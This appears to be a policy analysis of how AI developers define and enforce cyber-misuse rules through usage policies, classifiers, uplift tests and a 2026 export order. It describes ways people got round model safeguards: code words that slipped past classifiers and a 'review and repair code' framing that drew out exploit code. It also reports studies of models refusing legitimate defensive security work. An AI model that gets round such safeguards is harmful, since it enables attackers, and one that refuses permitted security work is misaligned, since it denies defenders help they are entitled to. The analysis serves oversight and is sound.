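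Malware reverse engineering is in the benign category. It usually produces an explanation of a captured program or a way to detect it. The attackers who wrote the program already know how it works, but a clear account of how it hides from antivirus software is useful to others writing new malware. The boundary is also hard to apply because Anthropic prohibits "debugging" malware, and analysts commonly study malware by running it in a debugger. Presumably the company means repairing malware that doesn't work. A classifier trained on examples might learn that distinction, or it might learn to react whenever "debugging" and "malware" appear together.

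The cyber classifiers don't cover game cheating. Many cheats intercept another program's functions and hide from anti-cheat software, so they do much the same things as the evasion techniques on the prohibited list. Anthropic evidently left them out because they do less harm, an exception that a rule based strictly on capability couldn't have made.

### Later models and the ban on codebreaking research

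Anthropic describes the outer limit differently for models released after Fable 5, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (version of 6 October 2026) sets out what vetted security professionals may do with these models. It lists some activities that remain forbidden to all of these professionals: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with stated malicious intent.

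This list is shorter than the July one and mostly describes results. It omits malware development, defence evasion, and command and control. The list isn't exhaustive, so their absence doesn't prove that Anthropic now allows them. But the programme lets approved red teams (groups that imitate attackers to test an organisation's defences) develop offensive tools and emulate real adversaries, and they could hardly do that without evasion or command and control. In July, even verified users were blocked from prohibited uses of Opus and Sonnet. Anthropic appears to have since moved several techniques from the category that nobody may use to the one that depends on authorisation.

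Some benign work now looks more restricted, at least on paper. Incident response and malware analysis are now among the activities for which professionals can seek verified access, though that may only mean that the classifiers often block them by mistake.

On 8 December 2026 Anthropic added a different kind of prohibition. Its *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* bans using Claude to develop new or improved methods of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems its security depends on. The accompanying safeguards also apply to verified professionals. Authorisation would be an odd test here, because an owner can give permission only for their own system, while a new attack on a standard algorithm affects everyone who uses it.

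The ban is therefore close to a pure capability clause, and like other such clauses, it can interfere with legitimate work. Anthropic says the safeguards may block some legitimate research in number theory, computational complexity and the design of new cryptography. It expects them to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on Opus. That figure is a poor measure of the burden on mathematicians, who are a small share of users and could lose a large share of their sessions.

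### OpenAI's definition by effect

OpenAI bans the use of its services to facilitate "cyber abuse", which it defines as compromising the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system. Protecting these three properties is the standard aim of computer security, and means keeping data unaltered, letting only the right people read it, and keeping systems working when their users need them. The ban includes dual-use activities if the user has malicious intent, lacks proper authorisation or exceeds it.

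Any one of those three conditions is enough. A system administrator who wipes the company's servers in revenge acts with malicious intent, even if their account had every permission needed. A penetration tester who strays from the agreed machines onto a supplier's network exceeds the authorisation, perhaps without meaning any harm. Most of Anthropic's eight items depend on a lack of authorisation, so the list handles the administrator's case poorly.

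OpenAI's sentence doesn't define "dual-use". The owner's permission can make a dual-use activity acceptable, but the first half of the definition seems to forbid an activity outright if it isn't dual-use. Writing ransomware for a company's own drill could fall into either category. Anthropic's lists are much longer, but a user can at least see from them which techniques the company considers dual-use.

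A definition by effect also needs amending less often. OpenAI's wording would cover a new way of disrupting a system, as Anthropic's 2023 wording would have. But a definition by effect gives a model very little guidance on a particular request, because software seldom compromises anything until someone runs it. The word "facilitate" extends OpenAI's ban to help given beforehand but doesn't specify how close the help must be to the harm. Teaching someone to program facilitates cyber abuse in a remote sense, though nobody thinks OpenAI meant to ban it.

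Developers who publish a model for download have to rely even more on written terms, because users can run it privately, where the developers can't apply a classifier or suspend an account. *Antares* (2026) describes small models trained to locate exploitable flaws in code, two of which their developers released publicly. The terms forbid "attacker enablement", malware development and unauthorised vulnerability discovery, so they define some forbidden uses by label and others by lack of authorisation, much as Anthropic does. The developers kept their most capable version for internal use, which limits its misuse more reliably than any written terms could.

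### Where the wording matches the export rules

The closest match is between OpenAI's definition and the bar on unauthorised use in License Exception ACE. Both name the same three properties of a system and make authorisation relevant. OpenAI didn't necessarily borrow from BIS, since security textbooks have used these three properties for decades. The export rule uses this test only to limit an exception, whereas OpenAI made it the main rule, so its policy covers requests E and F if the user means harm or lacks permission.

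Anthropic's item on bypassing security controls includes "monitoring tools", a phrase that also appears in the evasion clause of the Wassenaar definition. That definition covers software only if it gets past a defence *and* then takes data, changes data or redirects a program. Anthropic treats these parts separately, so getting past a defence without authorisation breaks the policy even if nothing follows, and the classifiers' prohibited list includes destructive software even if it evades no defence. Requiring either part instead of both makes the rule much broader and closes the gap that left request E outside the export control.

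The Wassenaar drafters controlled the command-and-control server but not the malware itself, so that researchers could exchange samples. Anthropic prohibits writing either one. This doesn't stop the exchange, because explaining an existing sample and writing a new one are separate requests to a model, and Anthropic classes the first as benign. An export officer can't separate the two as easily when a file crosses a border.

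Some export conditions have no counterpart in the policies. US law has a page-long definition of "specially designed", while Anthropic uses "designed to" three times in its computer section without defining it. ACE excludes many governments as recipients, whereas Anthropic may agree special terms with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. Anthropic's policy does cover export law indirectly, because it forbids users to break any applicable law and makes lawfulness a condition of the research exception. A tester who sends controlled know-how abroad without a required licence would lose that exception, even if the owner of the tested system had agreed to everything.

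### The six requests under two policies

The table shows how Anthropic's and OpenAI's written policies apply to each request and which category of Anthropic's July list the request would fall under.

| Request | Anthropic's usage policy | Anthropic's July category | OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy | Fact the model may not see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: find and fix a memory flaw | Allowed in the user's own code | Benign to high-risk, depending on the flaw | Allowed | Who owns the code |
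| B: proof-of-concept exploit | Allowed for use on authorised systems | High-risk dual use | Allowed with authorisation | Where the user will run it |
| C: hooking library for a security product | Allowed | No clear entry. Could resemble a rootkit | Allowed | Whether the product exists |
| D: hidden remote administration tool | Banned if the device's owner or the person tracked has not consented | Prohibited, as spyware | Banned without authorisation | Who owns the device and who has agreed |
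| E: encrypt files, delete backups | Banned as ransomware, unless it is authorised research | Prohibited | Banned without authorisation, and perhaps with it | Whether the owner ordered it |
| F: traffic generator | Banned if it is for denial of service. Allowed for testing one's own server | Prohibited if it counts as denial of service | Banned against a stranger's server | Whose server it is |

The two written policies reach nearly the same results, and most of them are right. Both would allow the defensive work in A, B and C, and both would ban D and E when someone uses them against a victim. They do better than the 2013 export definition, which missed E and F, but they do so by relying on the facts in the last column, which are often available to the user but not to the model.

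Applying Anthropic's July categories requires fewer of those facts and so produces larger errors, most clearly for Request B. Anthropic blocked the automatic generation of exploits partly because attackers can build them from public vulnerability reports and patches, but defenders checking a patch start from the same material. OpenAI lists patch validation among the main uses of its first tier of trusted access, so it too treats some of this work as a reason to check the user.

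For request F, a developer could sometimes have the model check the missing fact. A model working as an agent might ask the user to place a particular file on the target server before it sends any traffic. Companies that issue web certificates use a similar check to confirm who controls a site. The check would not help if the user only wants the program's code, or with the exploit in request B, because the user could later point either one at another server.

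## Turning a written rule into a classifier, and the errors that follow

A classifier learns a rule from examples, so what it blocks can differ from what the written rule forbids. These mistakes mostly affect people who do security work, because their requests look most like attacks.

### From written categories to a block

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described the method that Anthropic's later classifiers follow. They developed it to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the company then adapted it to hacking. It has five steps:

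1. **Write the categories.** Staff list harmful and harmless subjects in plain language. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry.
2. **Generate examples.** A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for every category. The developers multiply these by translating and rewording them, and by adding known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.
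3. **Train the classifiers.** The developers train one classifier to score requests and another to score answers while the main model is still writing them. Each score estimates how likely the text is to be harmful.
4. **Set a threshold.** The developers choose the score at which the system will act.
5. **Act.** The system stops the answer or, in some later models, passes the request to a weaker model.

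The harmless list matters as much as the harmful one. Sharma and colleagues call it essential for limiting false alarms, since a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry might well flag any mention of chemicals.

The written rule doesn't specify the classifier's threshold. The researchers tried many settings and kept those that caught the most jailbreaks within certain limits, one of which was to block at most 5% of single requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations. That 5% limit was a choice, and a stricter or looser one would have produced a different rule in practice from the same text.

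### Error rates in 2025 and 2026

The first prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype, and in an estimated 4,720 hours none of them found a jailbreak that extracted detailed answers to all ten test questions.

An improved version, trained on a rule about chemical weapons only, blocked 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts, while the main model without classifiers refused 14%. It raised the refusal rate on real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, a rough figure because it represents about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. When the researchers applied the same improvements to the original, broader rule, the rate was about 1.74%. The engineering was the same, so much of the difference probably comes from the scope of the rule.

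*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to the 2025 system, which judged requests and answers separately. Attackers exploited this separation by having the model use code words in its answers, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents. The new system judges each answer together with its request, and it works in two stages. A probe, which is a calculation on the main model's internal activity that takes very little compute, screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a slower classifier. In a month's trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests, and testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. According to the paper, OpenAI's classifiers also start with a stage that takes little compute, but that stage only identifies the topic, such as whether a conversation concerns biology.

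A rate of 0.05% would be hard to match in cybersecurity, because programmers ask chatbots about crashes, memory errors and permissions all day, while few people ask about nerve agents. Even for the weapons classifiers, the average understated the effect on some users. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in false alarms on chemistry questions.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes how the company trained its cyber classifiers. Anthropic began with exchanges that broke the rules, then added variants that imitated likely jailbreaks, and then attacks written by automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because these allow misuse on a large scale. In operation, a probe flags anything related to cybersecurity, and a second classifier helps decide whether to block it.

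*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic made the safety margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through.

A wide margin helps make up for the classifier's mistakes, because some harmful requests get a fairly low score and a lower threshold catches more of them. The margin also limits the harm from small jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only material that was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic also had a commercial reason for the margin, which let it release the model's other abilities widely without waiting for a more accurate classifier. Most users benefited from that choice, but its drawbacks fell mainly on people who work in security.

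Switching to a weaker model lessens this problem. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers it. Programmers who use the API get a plain refusal unless they enable switching, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Fable 5.1 switches so consistently in tests of hacking skill that Anthropic considers it nearly identical to Opus 4.8 on such tasks.

The weaker model, Opus 4.8, is also easier to misuse. SC Media reported a test in which an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a simple offensive task. The attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8. The arrangement therefore keeps the strongest abilities from attackers but leaves them a fairly good chance of getting help with simple tasks.

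### What Anthropic has published about Fable

At the launch in June 2026, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. This figure covers cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities, so the share due to cybersecurity alone was smaller. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, saw the model switch to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of its benchmark tasks. Both figures can be right because a benchmark contains a different mix of work from ordinary use.

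The classifiers prevented Fable 5 from making any progress on Anthropic's offensive tasks when nobody tried to evade them. This is a weak test of the safeguard because real attackers will try to evade it. The automated attacker's 5.4% result is more informative, although some of its tasks were as simple as encrypting files on a remote server.

Early users found the classifiers imprecise. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had diverted his routine work on incident response and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. If his experience was typical, the classifiers reacted to the subject of security more than to anything harmful in the requests.

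The classifier that Anthropic added after the June export order blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure for the increase. Anthropic's written categories count debugging as benign, so the fix widened the gap between the written rule and how it is applied.

Anthropic reversed some of this in September with Fable 5.1. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the new cyber safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives", and later that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. These are different claims, and part of the drop in interventions came from a change in the rule. Anthropic now lets the general public use the model to find vulnerabilities in source code, which it had previously blocked on purpose. Permitting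 those requests reduces interventions even if the classifier is no more accurate.

Anthropic still blocks the search for vulnerabilities in compiled programs. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software and attackers often don't, so the classifier can look at whether the user has provided source code, which it can observe, instead of whether they have permission. This works badly for a company checking a product it has bought, and for anyone whose supplier has gone out of business.

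The system card also reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers caught essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's coverage test. They blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5's classifiers did, but more than those of Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic used another language model to decide which sessions were purely defensive. If that model misjudges the same sessions as the classifiers, the test will miss those mistakes.

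### Why most blocks can be wrong

When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of what it blocks. Suppose a hypothetical service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the others.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 990 | 19,980 | 20,970 |
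| Allowed | 10 | 979,020 | 979,030 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier misses only ten harmful requests, but just 990 of its 20,970 blocks, or 4.7%, are correct. If it wrongly blocked only 0.05% of harmless requests, it would make about 500 mistaken blocks, and about two-thirds of all its blocks would be correct.

Widening the safety margin quickly increases the number of harmless requests blocked. Suppose the developer lowers the threshold, so that the classifier catches 99.9% of harmful requests but wrongly blocks 4% of the rest. It now stops nine more harmful requests and 19,980 more harmless ones, or 2,220 harmless requests for each additional harmful one. That may be worthwhile if one of the nine would have shut down a hospital, but it isn't if they would have produced clumsy malware that any antivirus program detects.

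An average error rate also doesn't show which users the errors affect. If a classifier wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests, and all of those fall among the 4% that concern security, it blocks half of all legitimate security requests while other users notice no problem. At the same 2% rate, a session of fifty harmless requests has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent. Real errors cluster by subject, so some sessions would have many and most would have none.

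### Whether models react to words or to function

The largest study of refusals in defensive security work, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), uses 2,390 real requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, with vague or evasive answers counted as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. The refusal rate was 43.8% for system hardening (closing off weak points in a system's configuration), 34.3% for malware analysis and zero for log analysis.

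Requests with words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. The paper calls the two groups semantically equivalent, but the students wrote them during different tasks, so the groups may differ in more than vocabulary.

Students were refused more often when they mentioned their authority, for example by writing that they were on the defending team (21.8% of the time, against 11.6% when they didn't). The rate reached 50% when a request contained both alarming words and a claim of authority, though the published percentages imply that only about ten requests did. When the researchers removed the claim from refused requests, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But if they reran only the refused requests, as their description suggests, the rate could only have fallen, so the safest conclusion is that claiming authority didn't help.

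Campbell and colleagues then tried to predict which requests the models would refuse. Predictions based on alarming words and claims of authority together scored 0.572, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827, so the models were doing more than matching a list of words. But such a summary mixes topic, tone and function, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

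*PurpCode* (2025), which presents a coding model trained to reason about safety, tests more directly whether alarming words cause refusals. It uses 589 new harmless programming requests built around terms from a catalogue of software weaknesses, and 750 harmless requests, taken from an older test, that superficially resemble malicious activity. The model answered over 90% appropriately and refused fewer than OpenAI's o4-mini or the Qwen3 models. Alarming words therefore need not cause refusals if developers train the model to avoid such errors.

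Models also make the opposite mistake. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) presents two requests that differ only in their opening lines. Both ask the model to search an organisation's cloud storage for files that seem to contain passwords, download them and erase the last day's logs. Three leading models refused one version and complied with the other. One pair of requests is not enough to estimate an error rate, but it shows that framing can affect a model's decision more than function does.

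Linder and colleagues propose judging the technical content instead, on five scales. One is how much of an attack the model would carry out. Scanning code for flaws scores low, writing exploits for those flaws scores higher, and finding and attacking targets online scores highest. Another is how often legitimate users make such a request, in effect a separate base rate for each kind of work. A developer could use these rates to set a looser threshold for analyzing logs than for erasing them.

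Together, these studies suggest that models respond to how much a request resembles an attack overall, which depends on both its words and its framing. None of them varied wording and function independently, by testing the same function in plain and alarming words and the same words with different functions.

They also concentrate on refusals by the model itself, which now account for a smaller part of the problem. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separates these refusals from blocks by a classifier. On a hard set of harmless requests that sound sensitive, covering many subjects, Anthropic's classifier blocked 17.4% of those sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. The classifier caused nearly three-quarters of the failures. On an older test of the same kind, current models themselves refuse fewer than 3% of requests. The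 competition study probably overstates how often today's models themselves refuse, and it leaves out the classifier, which now does most of the blocking.

### The six requests under Fable 5.1's classifiers

Fable 5.1's classifiers should allow request A, fixing a memory flaw, when the user supplies source code. They could still flag it by mistake, since Fable 5 had begun to flag this kind of routine debugging. Request B, a proof-of-concept exploit, goes to an Opus model by design, even when its only purpose is to check a patch. Request C, a library that intercepts other programs' functions, is the most likely to be flagged by mistake because it looks much like part of a rootkit. The name of the security product it belongs to may be the only sign that it isn't.

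The risk with request D, the hidden remote administration tool, is that the classifiers miss it, because a user can describe it as technical support software and mention the hiding only as a display setting. Request E closely resembles a task that Anthropic gives its automated attacker, which has to encrypt a victim's files, lock the key so that only the attacker can recover it, and contact a command server. The classifiers have therefore been exposed to plenty of complete ransomware, but this may help less when a user requests only an encryption routine. The classifiers could either miss request F, the traffic generator, or flag it wrongly.

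### How this differs from a vague export rule

A vague export rule does harm mostly by making people hold back, which leaves no record. A classifier blocks people directly, and its developer can count the blocks. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required the traffic to be kept for 30 days, partly to find false positives. Anthropic has the data to measure its errors far better than BIS could, although it has published only a few of the results.

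An exporter who believes a rule doesn't apply can go ahead and defend the decision later, but when a classifier blocks a request, the user can't proceed, even if the written policy clearly permits it.

A classifier's great advantage is that its developer can correct it quickly, whereas the Wassenaar states took four years to revise their text. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) set out the company's aim of reinforcing its classifiers against newly found jailbreaks "within days to weeks". A developer can move a threshold by changing one number, but retraining takes longer. Anthropic had a new cyber classifier ready 18 days after the June order. Its biology classifier, which had blocked almost all biology questions at launch, took two months to improve. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the rules to describe harmless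 uses in detail, consulted experts, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. Switches to the weaker model on biology questions fell by about 85%.

In these two cases, expanding what was blocked took less than three weeks, while narrowing it took two months. The expansion was backed by a government order, so the times aren't a fair comparison of engineering difficulty. The difference does reflect the pressures on a developer, since a missed attack can become a national security matter, while a diverted debugging session only leads to a complaint.

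Faster changes are also less open. BIS had to publish its 2015 proposal, so critics could object before it took effect, but a developer can move a threshold overnight without announcing it. Users then discover the new boundary when a request is refused.

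## Judging a request by what it adds to existing tools

A classifier with a wide safety margin blocks a lot of help that people could get from a free tool or an older model. An uplift test is meant to avoid this by forbidding a capability only if it exceeds what people can already do with existing tools. As those tools improve, an answer that is forbidden one year may be allowed the next. The result depends on the baseline, which is the set of tools an official or developer compares the model with.

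### Thresholds and foreign availability

Export officials have long made such comparisons, sometimes by putting a number in the control entry. The Wassenaar entry on digital computers covers only machines above a stated processing speed, and the member states have raised the figure repeatedly as ordinary computers became faster. A number is easy to check but goes out of date if nobody revises it. The encryption entry covers symmetric keys longer than 56 bits, a limit from the late 1990s that every modern web browser exceeds. Browsers mostly avoid licensing only because of separate provisions for mass-market products.

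The other way is to ask whether buyers can get the same thing abroad. If they can, a control achieves little. US law calls this foreign availability. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *§ 768.6 Criteria* requires that the item be available in fact, from a non-US source, in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality. BIS defines a sufficient quantity as one that would make the control ineffective. A foreign product doesn't count if it exists only as a prototype or works half as well. BIS weighs its own data together with evidence from industry and the Defense and State Departments.

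AI developers also use thresholds, but mostly for whole models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers whose policies name capabilities that would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that such thresholds are hard to set and evaluate for cyberattacks.

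The intrusion software entry has no threshold, probably because engineers have no agreed unit for how well a tool breaks into other machines, as they do for computer speed. An exploit that works on every copy of a program may work on none after a patch, so any score would depend on the state of other people's systems. FinFisher also didn't have to be technically advanced to endanger activists in Bahrain.

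Export controls come closest to judging a tool by what it adds to existing ones in their general exemption for publicly available software, but that exemption applies only if the item itself is public. A private tool can therefore need a licence even if it gives the buyer nothing that a public tool like Metasploit doesn't.

### Anthropic's rule on "high-uplift" vulnerabilities

Anthropic's July rules for Fable 5 applied an uplift test to one activity, finding vulnerabilities. This work was classed as low-risk or high-risk depending on what other models could find. Anthropic reasoned that if many models can find a flaw, it is better to let Fable find and fix it too, but if only Fable can find it, a jailbreak would give attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere.

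The same passage sets a second baseline by human skill: Anthropic also wanted to block the search for very complex vulnerabilities that typically only top security experts can identify. Once a rival releases a model as good as those experts, the first baseline would allow the search, but the second would still block it.

Anthropic didn't extend the test to its other cyber rules. It blocked the automatic generation of exploits whether or not other models could do it, and it prohibited writing malware although criminals can buy plenty. The malware rule is reasonable because refusing to write ordinary ransomware hardly hinders defenders, even though one more copy would add little to what attackers have. An uplift test is useful mainly where a refusal would hinder defenders.

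The rule's main drawback is that it counts only what attackers gain. The flaws that only the best model can find are also those a program's owner is least likely to find without it. In request A, where a user wants to find and fix a memory flaw, the rule allows help only with flaws that are easy to find.

### The June 2026 export order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was available to the general public, so only its classifiers and other safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's hacking abilities.

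The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms had already spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unblocks a wide range of hacking skills, but the AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one. Its red team lead, Xander Davies, wrote on release day that the team had extracted malicious answers to single questions within hours. After two more days, the team could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, as SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports.

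Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a different way past the safeguards. In general terms, they asked Fable 5 to review and repair code. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how someone could exploit one of them.

Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies called that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and shared no details of the threat.

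The order arrived shortly after five that afternoon in a letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use either model. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone that night.

Lutnick gave no specific reasons in the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds he cited: a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule that lets BIS require a licence for an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick didn't identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible.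 It also calls it odd that he relied on a rule about particular countries to restrict foreign nationals from every country.

He lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June he wrote in a second letter that talks with the company had "yielded significant progress", and exempted a list of organisations so they could use Mythos 5. The letter is quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. His statement, in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models.

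Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier for the reported technique. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* notes that the classifier only diverts the request, and Fable 5 itself can still find the same flaws. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick signed the order.

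### What each side compared

Anthropic argued that the bypass had given nobody anything new. It ran the tasks from Amazon's report on other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. In its June statement, Anthropic added that attackers had no reason to use Fable because other public models could find these flaws without any bypass.

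Katie Moussouris, who had advised the US delegation on the 2017 Wassenaar revision, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She thought nobody could meaningfully fix the bypass without weakening the model for defenders, because they need it most for repairing code. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that she and about 100 other security professionals signed an open letter calling on the government to rescind the order. They accepted that Anthropic's most capable models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but wrote that "they are not uniquely good at these tasks".

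Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the vulnerabilities Amazon reported, and anyone with access to the same models can repeat it. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because the code Amazon's researchers gave the model contained known vulnerabilities that Anthropic called relatively simple, and strong and weak models will both pass an easy test. Anthropic's published accounts don't report testing the technique on difficult vulnerabilities that nobody had yet found, which was the test that mattered.

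The exploit demonstration is also awkward for Anthropic because its July categories list exploit development among the work that Fable 5's classifiers should block, with no exemption for exploits that other models can write. Anthropic called the incident a borderline case involving routine defensive work. That may describe the harm fairly, but it relies on an argument about uplift, which the company's rule on exploits doesn't take into account.

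The government has explained its case only in brief statements. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that a trusted partner had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos's unrestricted abilities. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had imposed the controls "reluctantly" when he refused, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. An unnamed official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

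Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, elsewhere in the department. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. These statements don't include the evaluation, so outsiders can't check it as they can check Anthropic's comparison.

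The two sides disagreed less about what Fable 5 had done than about what to compare with other models. Anthropic compared Fable's answers with those of other models. Officials seem to have compared the model behind the safeguards, and to have treated any gap in the safeguards as something that might give access to that model. Both comparisons are reasonable. To justify the order, officials needed evidence that this gap gave access to Mythos's more dangerous abilities, and they published none. Anthropic needed evidence that it did not, which a test on simple flaws could not provide.

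On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department whether the capability was unique to one model, whether unrestricted models had it too, and whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). The statute that Lutnick cited already provides for part of this comparison, because officials who identify emerging technologies for control must consider their development in foreign countries, according to the text on FindLaw. The members also asked whether the department had followed the statute's procedures for consulting other agencies and notifying the public.

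Mayer Brown suggests a more predictable method, in which BIS could identify the technical parameters that concern it and then publish them in an existing holding category on the control list. Developers would then know the government's thresholds, as computer makers already do. So far they know only that the official who spoke to Axios expected any model at "Mythos level or above" to go through the administration first.

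### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic concluded that developers and governments lacked a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. In July it published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, on which it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A reviewer scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score, 4, is for output that matches a domain expert's or greatly speeds up an expert's work, with severe consequences if misused.
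- **Breadth:** how many different targets and tasks the technique works on. One that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets 0.

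The sum determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the result but not lower it. For example, they may raise it if a single output is dangerous enough by itself or if no quick fix exists.

Capability gain matters more than the other axes because a score of zero there ends the assessment at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the capability gain is zero because every scanner already detects the flaw, even though the model's output is essentially the same.

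The scale would not have settled the June dispute. On Anthropic's figures, the Amazon technique adds nothing to existing tools, so it rates CJS-0. A reviewer who accepts those figures would stop at the first axis, capability gain, and would not count that the technique was easy to use and soon became public. An official who thinks the technique opens a way to Mythos would score it high on capability gain, and its ease of use would then push the total towards the top of the scale. The two reviewers could at least see that they disagree about capability gain.

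Outside critics have focused on what the scores omit and who assigns them. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale with CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. The US government recently stopped basing its patching deadlines on CVSS, which doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed. Anthropic's four axes also don't account for where the model is running. A jailbreak of a customer service chatbot can get the same score as a jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's production systems, although the second could do far more damage.

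Resilient Cyber also objects that the companies whose models are at issue would own the scale. It would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a security organisation developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, but the objection is still sound. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The Forum represents more than one company, but its members develop the models that such a system would grade.

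### Who sets the baseline, and how it moves

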